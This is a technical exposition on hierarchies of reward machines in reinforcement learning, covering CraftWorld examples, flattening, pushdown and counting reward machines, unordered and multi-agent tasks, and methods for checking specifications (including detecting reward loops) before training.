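A single label can therefore take several applications of δ. When the agent steps on the sugarcane at the start of BOOK, they are:

| What happens | Machine and state | Context | Open calls | Label for the next application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | BOOK, b₀ | true | none | {sugarcane} |
| BOOK calls PAPER | PAPER, p₀ | ¬rabbit | b₀ → b₁ | {sugarcane} |
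| PAPER calls the leaf | leaf | ¬rabbit ∧ sugarcane | b₀ → b₁, p₀ → p₁ | {sugarcane} |
| the leaf returns | PAPER, p₁ | true | b₀ → b₁ | blank |

On the blank label the third case applies, and the hierarchy stops in p₁ with one open call.

The blank label prevents the hierarchy from using one label twice. Suppose the agent is in p₁ and the next label is {workbench, rabbit}. The workbench completes the paper, and BOOK continues in b₁, where the next event it needs is the rabbit. If δ continued with the original label, the same step would also start LEATHER. With the blank label, BOOK stays in b₁, and the agent has to reach the rabbit again on a later step. The agent never sees two events at once in CraftWorld, but it can in the box of coloured balls.

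### A complete run through BOOK

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trace an episode in which the agent makes the paper first. The stack column lists the open calls after each label.

| Label | Context on reaching the leaf | Machine afterwards | State afterwards | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | BOOK | b₀ | empty |
| {sugarcane} | ¬rabbit ∧ sugarcane | PAPER | p₁ | b₀ → b₁ by PAPER |
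| {workbench} | workbench | BOOK | b₁ | empty |
| { } | – | BOOK | b₁ | empty |
| {rabbit} | rabbit | LEATHER | ℓ₁ | b₁ → b₃ by LEATHER |
| {workbench} | workbench | BOOK | b₃ | empty |
| {table} | table | BOOK | b_A | empty |

After every label, the accumulated context is "true". The empty third label changes nothing. The first visit to the workbench leads to b₁ and the second to b₃ because the stack is different.

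The hierarchy accepts a trace that ends in an accepting state of the root with an empty stack, as this one does, so reaching p_A or ℓ_A is not enough. It rejects a trace that ends in a rejecting state of any machine, whatever is on the stack. All other traces are incomplete.

Like a single machine, a hierarchy changes state according to the labels, regardless of what the agent intends. If the agent heads for the sugarcane to make paper but crosses the rabbit's cell on the way, BOOK calls LEATHER and the agent has to drop its plan. The training method has to allow for such interruptions.

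### One label, several calls

In BOOK, a label opens at most one call that remains open afterwards. Higher hierarchies can open or close several on the same step. Take CAKE at the point where the batter is ready and the agent steps on the iron. The next stage is MILKBUCKETSUGAR, which calls MILKBUCKET, which calls BUCKET, which waits for iron. MILKBUCKETSUGAR can also begin with the sugar, so one of its two opening calls needs a context to keep them apart. Suppose that the designer puts ¬sugarcane on the call to MILKBUCKET. The label {iron} then starts four calls:

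| Calling machine | Called machine | Context of the call | Accumulated context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAKE | MILKBUCKETSUGAR | true | true |
| MILKBUCKETSUGAR | MILKBUCKET | ¬sugarcane | ¬sugarcane |
| MILKBUCKET | BUCKET | true | ¬sugarcane |
| BUCKET | leaf | iron | ¬sugarcane ∧ iron |

The leaf returns at once, which leaves BUCKET in its "has iron" state with three open calls on the stack. CAKE can't have more than three open calls between labels, because its height is 4 and the call to the leaf never stays open.

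The table also shows why contexts accumulate. The condition ¬sugarcane is on an edge of MILKBUCKETSUGAR, but iron, the event that starts the chain, is on an edge two machines further down. The hierarchy has to pass the condition down to the leaf to check both on the same label. Sugarcane doesn't have to appear in MILKBUCKET or BUCKET, so other tasks can use these machines unchanged.

Returns can follow one another in the same way. Suppose the agent has made the sugar and then the bucket, and now reaches the cow. MILKBUCKET is waiting for the cow, MILKBUCKETSUGAR for MILKBUCKET, and CAKE for MILKBUCKETSUGAR. On the label {cow}, MILKBUCKET calls the leaf, which returns and puts MILKBUCKET in its accepting state. MILKBUCKET then returns to MILKBUCKETSUGAR, which reaches its own accepting state and returns to CAKE. The stack is now empty, and the agent has only the last station left to visit.

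A single label can finish several nested machines like this, but it cannot also start the next machine, because processing continues with a blank label after every return.

### Why the first call to PAPER needs "not rabbit"

The context ¬rabbit keeps BOOK deterministic, as ¬decoration does for the coffee machine. Without it, the label {sugarcane, rabbit} would satisfy the exit conditions of both calls from b₀, one leading towards b₁ and the other towards b₂.

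With the context ¬rabbit, the call to PAPER requires a label that satisfies ¬rabbit ∧ sugarcane. The label {sugarcane, rabbit} does not satisfy this formula, so it starts only LEATHER. The context does not affect the other relevant labels, so {sugarcane} still starts PAPER and {rabbit} still starts LEATHER.

The context also determines which subtask has priority when both could start. On the label {sugarcane, rabbit}, the hierarchy calls LEATHER, and the agent has to come back for the sugarcane after making the leather. The designer could give paper priority instead by putting ¬sugarcane on the call to LEATHER and "true" on the call to PAPER. With ¬sugarcane on the call to LEATHER and ¬rabbit on the call to PAPER, the same label would start neither subtask, and the hierarchy would stay in b₀.

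The call to PAPER from b₂ does not need the context, because no other edge leaves b₂. In b₂, the label {sugarcane, rabbit} starts PAPER. If the designer had written ¬rabbit into the first edge of the PAPER machine instead, the condition would apply on every call, including calls from MAP, where the rabbit is irrelevant.

The general rule of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues is slightly stricter than the one for a single machine. The same label must not be able to start two calls from the same state if the calls lead to different states or use different machines. Overlapping formulas that lead to the same state are harmless in a single machine, but calls to different machines conflict even when they share a destination, because the next hierarchy state depends on which machine is running.

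The rule also covers edges to rejecting states. Suppose the grid contains lava, and the designer gives PAPER and LEATHER each an edge from the initial state to a rejecting state, with the formula "lava". The label {lava} can then start both calls from b₀. The task fails in either case, but the next hierarchy state is not unique, so the rule is broken. Changing the context on the call to PAPER to ¬rabbit ∧ ¬lava fixes this, because the label {lava} then starts only LEATHER, which rejects at once.

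### What a call does not control

A context applies only to the label that starts the call. Once PAPER is in p₁, the context is back to "true", and the agent can step on the rabbit on its way to the workbench without any effect. If PAPER had an edge back to p₀, the hierarchy would not check ¬rabbit when the machine left p₀ again. A context therefore cannot enforce a condition that must hold throughout a subtask, such as staying out of the lava. To enforce one, the designer has to add an edge to a rejecting state from every state of the called machine in which the agent could break the condition.

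Calls also restrict the order of events more than the phrase "paper and leather in either order" suggests. A sensible plan would be to pick up both the sugarcane and the rabbit, and then make both products at the workbench. BOOK processes this plan as follows:

| Label | {sugarcane} | {rabbit} | {workbench} | {workbench} | {table} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | p₁ | p₁ | b₁ | b₁ | b₁ |

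PAPER is running when the agent reaches the rabbit, so the hierarchy ignores the rabbit. The first visit to the workbench completes the paper, and the second does nothing because LEATHER has not started. The agent is still in b₁ at the end and has to go back for the rabbit. The agent can complete the two subtasks in either order, but it must finish one before it can make progress on the other.

This follows from the call stack, which can hold one call inside another but not two side by side. To accept the gather-first plan, BOOK itself has to track which materials the agent has and which products it has made, with states for the combinations. Separate machines could then no longer handle the paper and the leather.

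## Choosing between a flat machine, a hierarchy and richer machines

A designer who finds the call stack too restrictive, for instance because the agent should gather all its materials first, can use a single machine instead. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, so a single reward machine can express any task that a hierarchy can. The choice between them depends mostly on size and reuse. Neither suits tasks that need unlimited memory, have many subtasks in no fixed order, or involve several agents at once.

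### Flattening a hierarchy

Two hierarchies are equivalent if, for every trace, both accept it, both reject it, or neither accepts nor rejects it. The third case covers unfinished tasks. The paper's appendix gives this definition, and the proof relies on it. The main text words it differently, so that the flat machine would have to reject every trace the hierarchy does not accept, including those of unfinished tasks.

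To flatten a hierarchy, the algorithm replaces each call with a copy of the called machine. It begins with the machines of height 2, which call only flat machines, and works upwards to the root. Edges that call the leaf stay as they are. For a call from state u to state u′, it does the following:

1. Copy the states of the called machine, except the initial and accepting ones. State u takes the place of the initial state, and u′ takes the place of the accepting state.
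2. Name each copied state after the call, so that copies from different calls stay separate.
3. Copy the edges. Those that leave the initial state also get the context of the call, joined to their formula by "and". The others keep their formula.
4. Keep any rejecting states as rejecting states, because a failure in any machine fails the whole task.

BOOK has four calls to PAPER or LEATHER, and each of these machines has one state between its initial and accepting states. Flattening therefore adds four states to the five of the root:

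| From | Formula | To |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | sugarcane ∧ ¬rabbit | p₁ (b₀ → b₁) |
| p₁ (b₀ → b₁) | workbench | b₁ |
| b₀ | rabbit | ℓ₁ (b₀ → b₂) |
| ℓ₁ (b₀ → b₂) | workbench | b₂ |
| b₁ | rabbit | ℓ₁ (b₁ → b₃) |
| ℓ₁ (b₁ → b₃) | workbench | b₃ |
| b₂ | sugarcane | p₁ (b₂ → b₃) |
| p₁ (b₂ → b₃) | workbench | b₃ |
| b₃ | table | b_A |

The names in brackets record what was on the call stack, so the flat machine has a separate p₁ for each call to PAPER. Its nine states match the nine hierarchy states that BOOK can occupy between labels, and the proof of equivalence shows that every kind of transition preserves this matching.

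The result is not always the smallest flat machine. Here, ℓ₁ (b₁ → b₃) and p₁ (b₂ → b₃) both lead to b₃ once the agent reaches the workbench, so the designer can merge them, which leaves eight states.

### Why a context must be checked only once

A context should be checked only at the start of a call. The steps above ensure this if the called machine never returns to its initial state. But suppose the grid has a river that washes the sugarcane away, so PAPER has an edge from p₁ back to p₀ with the formula "water". In the flat machine, b₀ replaces p₀, so this edge leads to b₀. The flat machine then checks ¬rabbit again and also allows LEATHER to start even though the paper is unfinished.

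The following trace separates the two machines:

| Label | {sugarcane} | {water} | {sugarcane, rabbit} | {workbench} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | p₁ | p₀ | p₁ | b₁ (paper made) |
| Faulty flat machine | p₁ | b₀ | ℓ₁ | b₂ (leather made) |

If the agent continues with {rabbit}, {workbench} and {table}, the hierarchy accepts the trace, while the flat machine is still in b₂ and needs sugarcane to advance.

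Furelos-Blanco and colleagues solve this by changing the called machine before copying it. They add a duplicate of the initial state, p̂₀, with the same outgoing edges as p₀, and redirect to p̂₀ every edge that led back to p₀. The machine is now in p₀ only at the start of a call, and the algorithm adds the context to the edges out of p₀ but not to those out of p̂₀. This change adds one state to every copy of the machine.

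### How much larger the flat machine can be

Copying makes the flat machine much larger when the copied machines contain copies themselves. To prove this, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use a hierarchy with one machine at each height. Every machine has three states in a row, joined by two edges. In the lowest machine, the first edge requires event a and the second requires event b. In every other machine, both edges call the machine one level down. The task at height 2 is therefore a, b, a, b, and each further level doubles the length of the sequence.

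A hierarchy of height h has h machines with three states each, or 3h states. For the flat version, write F(h) for the number of states. The top machine contributes three states. Each of its two calls adds a copy of the flattened machine below, without the initial and accepting states:

F(h) = 3 + 2 × (F(h − 1) − 2) = 2F(h − 1) − 1

Starting from F(1) = 3, this gives 5, 9, 17 and so on, so F(h) = 2ʰ + 1. The number of edges also grows linearly in the hierarchy, as 2h, and exponentially in the flat machine, as 2ʰ.

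| Height | States in the hierarchy | States when flat | Edges in the hierarchy | Edges when flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 33 | 10 | 32 |
| 6 | 18 | 65 | 12 | 64 |
| 7 | 21 | 129 | 14 | 128 |
| 8 | 24 | 257 | 16 | 256 |
| 9 | 27 | 513 | 18 | 512 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,025 | 20 | 1,024 |

The hierarchy has fewer states than the flat machine only at height 4 and above. At height 10 it has 30 states, compared with 1,025 for the flat machine. Merging states cannot shrink this flat machine, because each state represents a different number of remaining events.

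### When a hierarchy saves nothing

By the theorem, the flat machine can be exponentially larger than the hierarchy in the worst case. For BOOK, however, the hierarchy is larger. It has 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 states without the leaf, while the flat machine has 9 even before merging. Both have nine edges.

Each called machine in a hierarchy has its own initial and accepting states, which disappear in a flat machine. A called machine with U states adds U states to the hierarchy, however often other machines call it, but adds U − 2 states to the flat machine for every call. A three-state machine such as PAPER therefore saves states only from the fourth call, and a five-state machine such as COMPASS from the second.

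Applying the same count to all the CraftWorld tasks above height 1, with the smallest machine for each task, gives these totals:

| Task | Height | States in the hierarchy | States when flat, before merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILKBUCKET | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| BOOK | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| MAP | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| MILKBUCKETSUGAR | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| BOOKQUILL | 3 | 20 | 24 |
| CAKE | 4 | 22 | 15 |
| All thirteen tasks together | – | 52 | 102 |

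CAKE is the highest hierarchy in the set, but it is smaller as a flat machine because it uses most of its parts only once or twice. The saving from using hierarchies appears in the last row, because a designer who wants all thirteen tasks writes PAPER once for PAPER, BOOK, MAP and BOOKQUILL. Four separate flat machines would each contain at least one copy of it.

In the extreme case, a hierarchy only adds size. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe a chain in which every machine has two states and a single edge that calls the next machine down. A chain of height h has 2h states, while the equivalent flat machine has two at any height.

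Their rule of thumb is that a hierarchy is worthwhile if the machines at one height make more calls than there are machines at the height below. The doubling example meets this condition because each machine makes two calls to one machine. The two-state chain doesn't, because it has one call for one machine. The rule identifies reuse but doesn't guarantee fewer states. At height 2, the doubling hierarchy meets the condition but has six states, while the flat machine has five.

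For a single short task, a flat machine is usually easier to write and read. A hierarchy makes more sense for a family of tasks with shared parts, or for a task that repeats a large part several times. It can also be useful even when it saves no states, because the agent can train on each called machine separately.

### Tasks that need unlimited memory

Suppose the agent may visit place A any number of times and must then visit place C the same number of times. No reward machine can specify this task for every number of visits. A machine with m states would have to distinguish the m + 1 counts 0, 1, 2, …, m, so at least two counts must lead to the same state. If these are 3 and 5, the machine gives the same result for three visits to C in both cases, although they complete the task only after three visits to A.

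A flat reward machine can recognise only regular languages, which are the patterns a finite automaton can recognise. Every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, so hierarchies have the same limit. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) attribute this limit to the rule that a machine cannot call itself, directly or through other machines. Their pushdown reward machine adds a stack of unlimited depth to a finite automaton. Unlike a call stack, this stack can hold any symbols the designer chooses.

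At each transition, a pushdown reward machine reads its current state, the label and the symbol on top of the stack. It then moves to a new state, replaces the top symbol with a possibly empty string of symbols, and gives a reward. It can also make silent moves, which read no label. These machines cover the deterministic context-free languages, which include matched brackets and the nested calls of a computer program.

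The main example is a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and return to the exit by the same route. On the way in, the machine puts each step on the stack. If the agent goes up, up and right, the top symbol is "right", so the first step back must be left. The machine removes that symbol, which leaves "up" on top, so the next step must be down. The same happens with the other "up". The stack is empty when the agent has retraced the whole route.

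If episodes have a maximum length, a finite machine can handle even this task, but it may need far more states than the maze's pushdown machine, which has four. Ten steps in four directions allow up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 routes, and the finite machine must encode a separate way back for each.

The complexity moves to the policy, which may have to take the stack into account. With four symbols and a maximum depth of ten, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks, including the empty one, and a tabular agent that sees the whole stack needs separate estimates for each. An agent that sees only the top symbol has to distinguish five cases, and one that sees the top two has to distinguish 21. In general, the table grows exponentially with the length of the episode if the agent sees the whole stack, but its size depends only on k and the number of symbols if the agent sees only the top k symbols.

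In the maze, the top symbol is enough to choose the next step back. Varricchione and colleagues give a general test for whether the top k symbols are enough, which is to solve the task with the whole stack and compare situations that differ only below those symbols. If such situations always have the same value and the same best actions, the agent loses nothing by seeing only k symbols. The test requires a maximum stack depth. It can also fail when k symbols are enough to choose the best action. For example, two routes to the same maze cell may end with the same step but differ in length, so with discounting their values differ even though the best next action is the same.

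For some tasks, the agent needs to see further down the stack. In a test with one to five paint stains, the stack held one symbol per stain, and the agent had to ask for the right amount of soap. Agents that saw more of the stack did better, and only the agent that saw all five symbols performed optimally.

In the maze experiments, the agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task on grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while the agent that saw the whole stack learned it only on the smallest. In a harder version with several treasures, the top-symbol agent succeeded on both grids tested and the whole-stack agent on neither.

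The stack also helped in a continuous environment. The agent first had to touch eight numbered balls, and the machine stored on the stack whether each number was odd or even. The agent then had to touch one of two other balls, depending on the top symbol, until the stack was empty. On the larger of two maps, the agent with the pushdown machine completed the task consistently from the twentieth training episode. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which had its own memory but no access to the machine, did not learn the task.

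### Counters instead of a stack

Bester and colleagues proposed the counting reward automaton, which adds counters to a reward machine. A transition can add or subtract a constant from a counter, and can depend on whether the counter is zero. A task that requires equal numbers of visits to A and C needs only one counter. It goes up at A and down at C, and the task is complete when it returns to zero.

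With a single counter, the automaton is strictly less expressive than a pushdown machine, and Varricchione and colleagues give a procedure for translating it into one. With two or more counters, it can compute anything a general computer can, so it can express tasks that a machine with one stack cannot.

This power can have a drawback, because the policy has to take the counter values into account. When the task is to make equal numbers of visits, the values grow only linearly with the length of the episode. When the task is to retrace a route, the counters have to encode the whole route as numbers. Varricchione and colleagues use one base-4 digit per step, so a ten-step route can require numbers of around a million. They also prove that for a similar task, reading a string of zeros and ones followed by its mirror image, the number of counter settings that any counting automaton needs grows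 exponentially with the string's length.

The experiments show this difference. In one task, the agent moved on a grid where each visit to A had a 50% chance of turning that cell into B. After seeing B, the agent had to visit C as many times as it had visited A. A pushdown agent with access to the top stack symbol learned the task, as did a counting agent trained with counterfactual experience, which is extra training examples showing what the machine would have done with the same step in other situations. Plain Q-learning with a counter and the pushdown agent with access to the whole stack both performed worse.

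In the maze, the counting agent with plain Q-learning succeeded only on the smallest grid, and the one with counterfactual experience succeeded on none. The set-up partly explains this result. A counting automaton can add only constants, so encoding each new step took more and more operations, and the episodes had a limit on computing time. The maze was also chosen to favour a stack, and Varricchione and colleagues recommend choosing between the two machines case by case.

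### Many subtasks in any order

Ten errands that can be done in any order need only finite memory, but a single machine takes 1,024 states to track which are done. A hierarchy can move the steps of each errand into a called machine, but the root still needs all 1,024 states.

The designer can shrink the root by grouping the errands. With five pairs, the root needs 32 states and each pair needs a four-state machine, for a total of 52 states. But the agent must then finish one pair before it starts another, which permits only 3,840 of the 3,628,800 possible orders and may exclude the best one.

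Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, keep every order available and reduce what the agent has to learn instead. Their example is a grid in which the agent must bring boxes to a station, one at a time. The specification passes through three forms:

- In a numeric reward machine, the designer writes "collect a box, then go to the station, until no boxes are left". This takes two working states for any number of boxes.
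- An algorithm expands it into an agenda reward machine. Each state has a label with the remaining subtasks, the current objective and the distance from the initial state. States with the same label merge.
- A coupled reward machine splits each state that offers a choice into one state per available subtask. The agent occupies all of these coupled states at once until it completes one of the subtasks.

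Every coupled state now has exactly one subtask, such as "reach box 2", so the agent can use the same policy for box 2 whatever else remains. With eight boxes it learns nine policies, one for each box and one for the station. To choose the order, it stores one estimate for each state, the number of steps left in the task. If the estimate is 12 steps when it starts with box 1 and 10 when it starts with box 2, it goes to box 2 first.

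The coupled machine still grows exponentially with the number of boxes. For eight boxes, it has 1,279 working states, each with its own estimate. But an estimate is one number, while a policy needs values for every action in every cell. Learning the policies is therefore most of the work, and that work grows only in proportion to the number of subtasks.

When subtasks have separate policies, the fastest way to finish one subtask may be bad for the next. For example, an agent that hits one moving ball at full speed may overshoot the ball it needs afterwards. Levina and colleagues therefore make the reward for a subtask depend on the length of the whole episode. They prove that tabular Q-learning with this reward is still guaranteed to find an optimal solution if the rewards along the way are zero or negative. When they removed this adjustment in the ball environment, the agent settled on worse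 solutions. Within each run, the agent always started from the same position, so a policy could adapt to one best order of subtasks. Varied starts would be a harder test, because the same policy would have to suit several orders.

In the box task, their agent found an optimal policy with both two and eight boxes. The one-layer option method of Toro Icarte and colleagues was fastest with two boxes but failed to converge with eight. With more than five boxes, the ordinary reward machines did not fit in memory. On a simulated running robot, the coupled method started more slowly than training with counterfactual experience when there were three positions to reach in any order, but it was the only method that succeeded with four. The experiments did not include a hierarchy of reward machines, so they do not show how the two approaches compare in practice.

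The method also handles a narrower range of tasks than a general reward machine. Its numeric variables must be whole numbers within fixed limits and can only count down. The subtasks in a group must be possible in any order, and the agent may complete only one of them per step.

### Several agents at once

With one call stack, only one subtask can make progress at a time, which is a poor fit for a team whose members should work in parallel. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (Zheng and Yu, 2024) proposes MAHRM, a framework with its own definition of a hierarchy. A machine in MAHRM can start several subtasks at once, each with its own group of agents. The groups must not overlap, and together they must include every agent assigned to the larger task.

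One of their test environments has three agents, four buttons and a door that opens only while agents are pressing two of the buttons. In one solution, two agents hold down buttons a and b while the third goes through. The third agent then presses button c on the other side while the agent at a keeps holding its button, which lets the agent at b through. Finally, the two agents who are through press c and d to let the last one through.

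There are four such solutions and six ways to assign three agents to the roles, which makes 24 paths to success. A flat machine for the task has 32 states. In MAHRM, the designer writes each solution once, with placeholders for the agents, and a higher-level policy decides which agent takes which role. The top machine has two states, the machines for the four solutions have four each, and the machines for the five basic events (four for the buttons and one for the other room) have two each. The total is 28 states, only slightly fewer than in the flat machine. The advantage is that no single machine has more than four states, and that a policy such as "press button a" concerns just one agent.

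Zheng and Yu compared MAHRM with three other methods. One splits the team's machine into a smaller one for each agent, another gives every agent the full machine and lets it learn independently, and the third has a central policy that picks a subtask for each agent. In the door task, MAHRM learned efficiently, while none of the others found a workable policy. MAHRM also did best when two, three or five agents had to reach the same number of landmarks, and when three agents had to collect objects, some of them simultaneously. The method that splits the machine did well on the landmarks after long training, but its performance was unstable because the smaller machines cannot handle several agents arriving at once.

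MAHRM's main drawback is how much work it takes to specify a task. In the door task, the designer has to know the four solutions in advance and write a machine for each, so the agents learn how to carry out a plan and who should do what, but not the plan itself. Zheng and Yu acknowledge that this requires a great deal of human knowledge, and they leave it to future work to learn the machines from experience.

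## Checking the specification before training

Training is an inefficient way to find mistakes in a reward machine. If an agent fails to learn, the cause may be the machine, the learning algorithm or too little practice, and if it succeeds, it may have learned the wrong task. Because a reward machine is a finite diagram, a program can search it for many kinds of mistake before training. This search relies on the labels being correct, and it does not show whether a trained policy will follow the machine.

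The main example is BOOK in a grid with lava, which the agent must never touch. Suppose the designer gives every unfinished state of PAPER and LEATHER an edge labeled "lava" to a rejecting state, and adds ¬lava to the other edges of both machines. The context of the first call to PAPER becomes ¬rabbit ∧ ¬lava. The designer leaves the rest of the root unchanged because PAPER and LEATHER handle nearly all of the task.

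### Test traces

A test trace is a list of labels together with the verdict that the designer expects: accept, reject or neither. Five tests for BOOK give these results:

| Trace | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| {sugarcane}, {workbench}, {rabbit}, {workbench}, {table} | accept | accept |
| {sugarcane}, {workbench}, {table} | neither | neither |
| {sugarcane}, {lava} | reject | reject |
| {sugarcane}, {workbench}, {rabbit}, {workbench}, {lava} | reject | neither |
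| {sugarcane}, {rabbit}, {workbench}, {workbench}, {table} | accept | neither |

The fourth test exposes a mistake in how the hierarchy handles lava. In b₀, b₁ and b₂, the label {lava} starts a call to PAPER or LEATHER, which rejects at once. In b₃, the only call is to the leaf with the context "table", so {lava} has no effect. An agent that touched the lava in b₃ and then reached the table would get the full reward.

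The fifth test is a plan to gather both materials before making anything. The machine works as written, but it does not accept this plan, which the designer would have been happy with.

The tests should also include traces that leave the task unfinished. If BOOK rejected the second trace, the episode would end although the agent could still complete the task. A reasonable minimum is a set of traces that uses every edge at least once and tries every kind of failure from every state. BOOK has eight hierarchy states in which the task is still open, so eight traces that end in lava would cover that failure. Seven of them pass, but the one that reaches lava in b₃ does not. Testing PAPER and LEATHER separately would miss this fault because it is in the root.

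### Determinism and reachable accepting states

To check that a flat machine is deterministic, a program takes each pair of edges that lead from one state to different states and checks that no label satisfies both formulas. This is easy for formulas in disjunctive normal form, which consist of alternatives joined by "or". Two alternatives exclude each other exactly when one contains an event that the other negates, provided that neither contradicts itself. The program compares each alternative in one formula with each alternative in the other, so two formulas with three alternatives each need nine comparisons.

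In a hierarchy, the program compares exit conditions instead of the formulas on the edges. For the two calls from b₀, these are:

PAPER: sugarcane ∧ ¬rabbit ∧ ¬lava

LEATHER: (rabbit ∧ ¬lava) ∨ lava

The PAPER condition excludes the first LEATHER alternative because of the rabbit and the second because of the lava, so BOOK is deterministic in b₀. With the old context, ¬rabbit, BOOK would have failed this check, even though PAPER and LEATHER are each deterministic on their own. So after changing a machine's first edges, the designer has to repeat the check for every machine that calls it, directly or through other machines.

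The check can also report conflicts that never arise in practice, such as one between sugarcane and a rabbit, which never share a cell in CraftWorld. The designer can give the program a list of impossible labels or add the missing negation anyway. Adding the negation is safer if someone later uses the machine in another environment.

Other mistakes leave the agent unable to finish. A forward search from the initial state, ignoring edges with contradictory formulas, shows whether any path leads to an accepting state. A backward search from the accepting states finds traps, which are non-rejecting states from which success is impossible. If the designer forgets the edge from b₂ to b₃, the forward search still finds a route through b₁, but the backward search shows that an agent that makes the leather first can never complete the book.

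These searches check only the diagram. An edge that requires coffee and the office on the same step passes both, even though no cell in the office grid has both marks. Restricting the searches to labels that can occur in the grid catches this case.

### Comparing the machine with another specification

Test traces reveal only the mistakes the designer thought to test for. A property such as "the machine accepts no trace that contains lava" covers all traces. To check it, the designer writes a second automaton with two states, "no lava so far" and "lava seen". A program then searches the pairs of states that the two automata can reach together on the same labels. The property fails if BOOK can be in b_A while the other automaton is in "lava seen".

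There are infinitely many traces but only finitely many pairs. If all rejecting states count as one, BOOK has ten hierarchy states between labels, which makes at most 20 pairs. The program visits them in order of distance from the start, so the first violation it finds is also a shortest one:

{sugarcane}, {workbench}, {rabbit}, {workbench}, {lava, table}

The last label has two events, which CraftWorld does not allow. If the search uses only labels with at most one event, the shortest counterexample has six labels and ends with {lava}, {table}. The first counterexample is still useful because it shows that b₃ needs both an edge to a rejecting state on "lava" and ¬lava on the edge to b_A.

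The same method can compare two complete reward machines. It searches for a pair of states with different verdicts, or for a label on which the machines give different rewards. For the 2018 and 2022 drawings of the coffee task, the shortest trace on which the machines differ is {coffee}, {office, decoration}, for which only the 2018 machine gives a reward of 1. A designer can also write the task as a temporal-logic formula, translate it into a machine and compare that with the handwritten one. If the search finds no difference, the two machines agree on traces of every length. Both may still be wrong if the designer misunderstood the task in the same way when writing the formula and the machine.

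### A reward loop

A machine can give the right verdict on every trace and still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the designer wants to draw the agent towards the coffee and adds a reward of 0.1 for each arrival there. Once the agent has coffee, the machine has these edges:

| From | Formula | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (at the coffee point) | ¬coffee | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ (carrying coffee elsewhere) | coffee | u₁ | 0.1 |
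| u₂ (carrying coffee elsewhere) | office ∧ ¬coffee | u_A | 1 |

The office is ten steps from the coffee, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent in u₁ can walk straight to the office, or it can step off the coffee point and back on for ever, earning 0.1 on every second step. The two returns are:

delivering: 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

looping: 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) = 0.1 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.47

The optimal policy never delivers the coffee. A better learning algorithm would only find the loop more reliably.

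A program can find this fault by searching for cycles whose rewards add up to more than zero. Reversing the sign of every reward turns these into cycles of negative length, which standard shortest-path algorithms such as Bellman–Ford can detect. Here the rewards on the cycle u₁ → u₂ → u₁ add up to 0.1, and the program can report the labels that produce it: { } then {coffee}, repeated.

This search doesn't require the map or the discount factor. Trial runs could easily miss the problem, because delivering is worth more than looping if the office is at most eight steps away, so an agent in a small test grid would behave as intended. In the original grid, raising the discount factor to 0.99 increases the advantage of looping, which is then worth about 4.97, compared with about 0.91 for delivering.

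Lowering the reward from 0.1 to 0.08 would make delivery slightly better at ten steps, but not at eleven. A more robust fix is to reward the coffee only once, or to subtract 0.1 when the agent leaves the coffee point, so that the cycle adds up to zero.

A positive cycle can be intentional, as in the patrol task, which is meant to reward the agent on every round. Discounting also makes the order of rewards matter. If a cycle gives a reward of 0.1 and then −0.1 one step later, the rewards add up to zero, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the agent gains 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 on the first round. A careful check therefore also includes calculating the discounted value of cycles whose rewards add up to zero or slightly less.

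*ARM-FM* (2025), which uses language models to write reward machines, includes a checklist for reviewing them. The reviewer must confirm that the machine has as few states as possible, that every change in an important event is covered by its own edge or a default one, and that the size of the rewards does not allow reward hacking, where the agent earns reward without the intended behaviour. The checklist also asks for positive rewards for progress, the kind of reward that led to the coffee loop. A cycle search shows definitively whether the diagram contains loops, without relying on the reviewer's judgement.

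### Checking a hierarchy without flattening it

Flattening a hierarchy makes all of these checks possible, but the flat machine may be exponentially larger. *Model Checking of Hierarchical State Machines* (2001) showed that a program can check linear-time requirements, which concern single runs of the machine, without flattening. Alur's *Formal Analysis of Hierarchical State Machines* surveys which other checks don't require flattening.

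Alur gives the example of a digital clock. The top machine has 24 states for the hours. Each hour state calls a machine with 60 states for the minutes, and each minute state calls a machine with 60 states for the seconds. The hierarchy has 144 states, while the flat version has 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400. To check whether a state is reachable, a program searches each machine once, stores which exits it can reach, and reuses the answer at every call. If each machine has one initial state, as in a hierarchy of reward machines, the search time grows linearly with the size of the hierarchy.

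Alur's machines have no contexts, so a search of reward machines must also check that a call's context allows the called machine to start before treating the call as possible. For example, a call to PAPER with the context ¬sugarcane ∧ ¬lava could never begin, although PAPER can finish when other edges call it.

A property automaton requires more work, because the property may be in different states when a machine is called. For the lava property, the program analyses PAPER once for each starting state. If PAPER starts with "no lava so far", it can finish only in that state, and if it starts with "lava seen", it finishes with "lava seen". The program can then treat each call in BOOK as an edge with a known effect. When the property is a temporal-logic formula, the number of states in its automaton can grow exponentially with the formula's length. For infinite traces and a hierarchy with one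 initial state per machine, Alur gives a time bound that is linear in the size of the hierarchy but rises by a factor of eight with each symbol added to the formula.

No such shortcut is known for comparing two hierarchies. Their calls start and finish at different times, so a program cannot analyse one machine from each as a fixed pair. In the worst case, it has to explore combinations of the flattened states. Two versions of the doubling hierarchy from the previous section, each with height 10 and 1,025 flat states, have up to about 1.05 million combinations. Checking whether one deterministic hierarchy accepts everything that another accepts is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. If the second specification is flat, the program can treat it like a property automaton and avoid flattening the hierarchy.

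| Check | What the program has to examine in a hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Test traces | only the hierarchy states that the trace visits |
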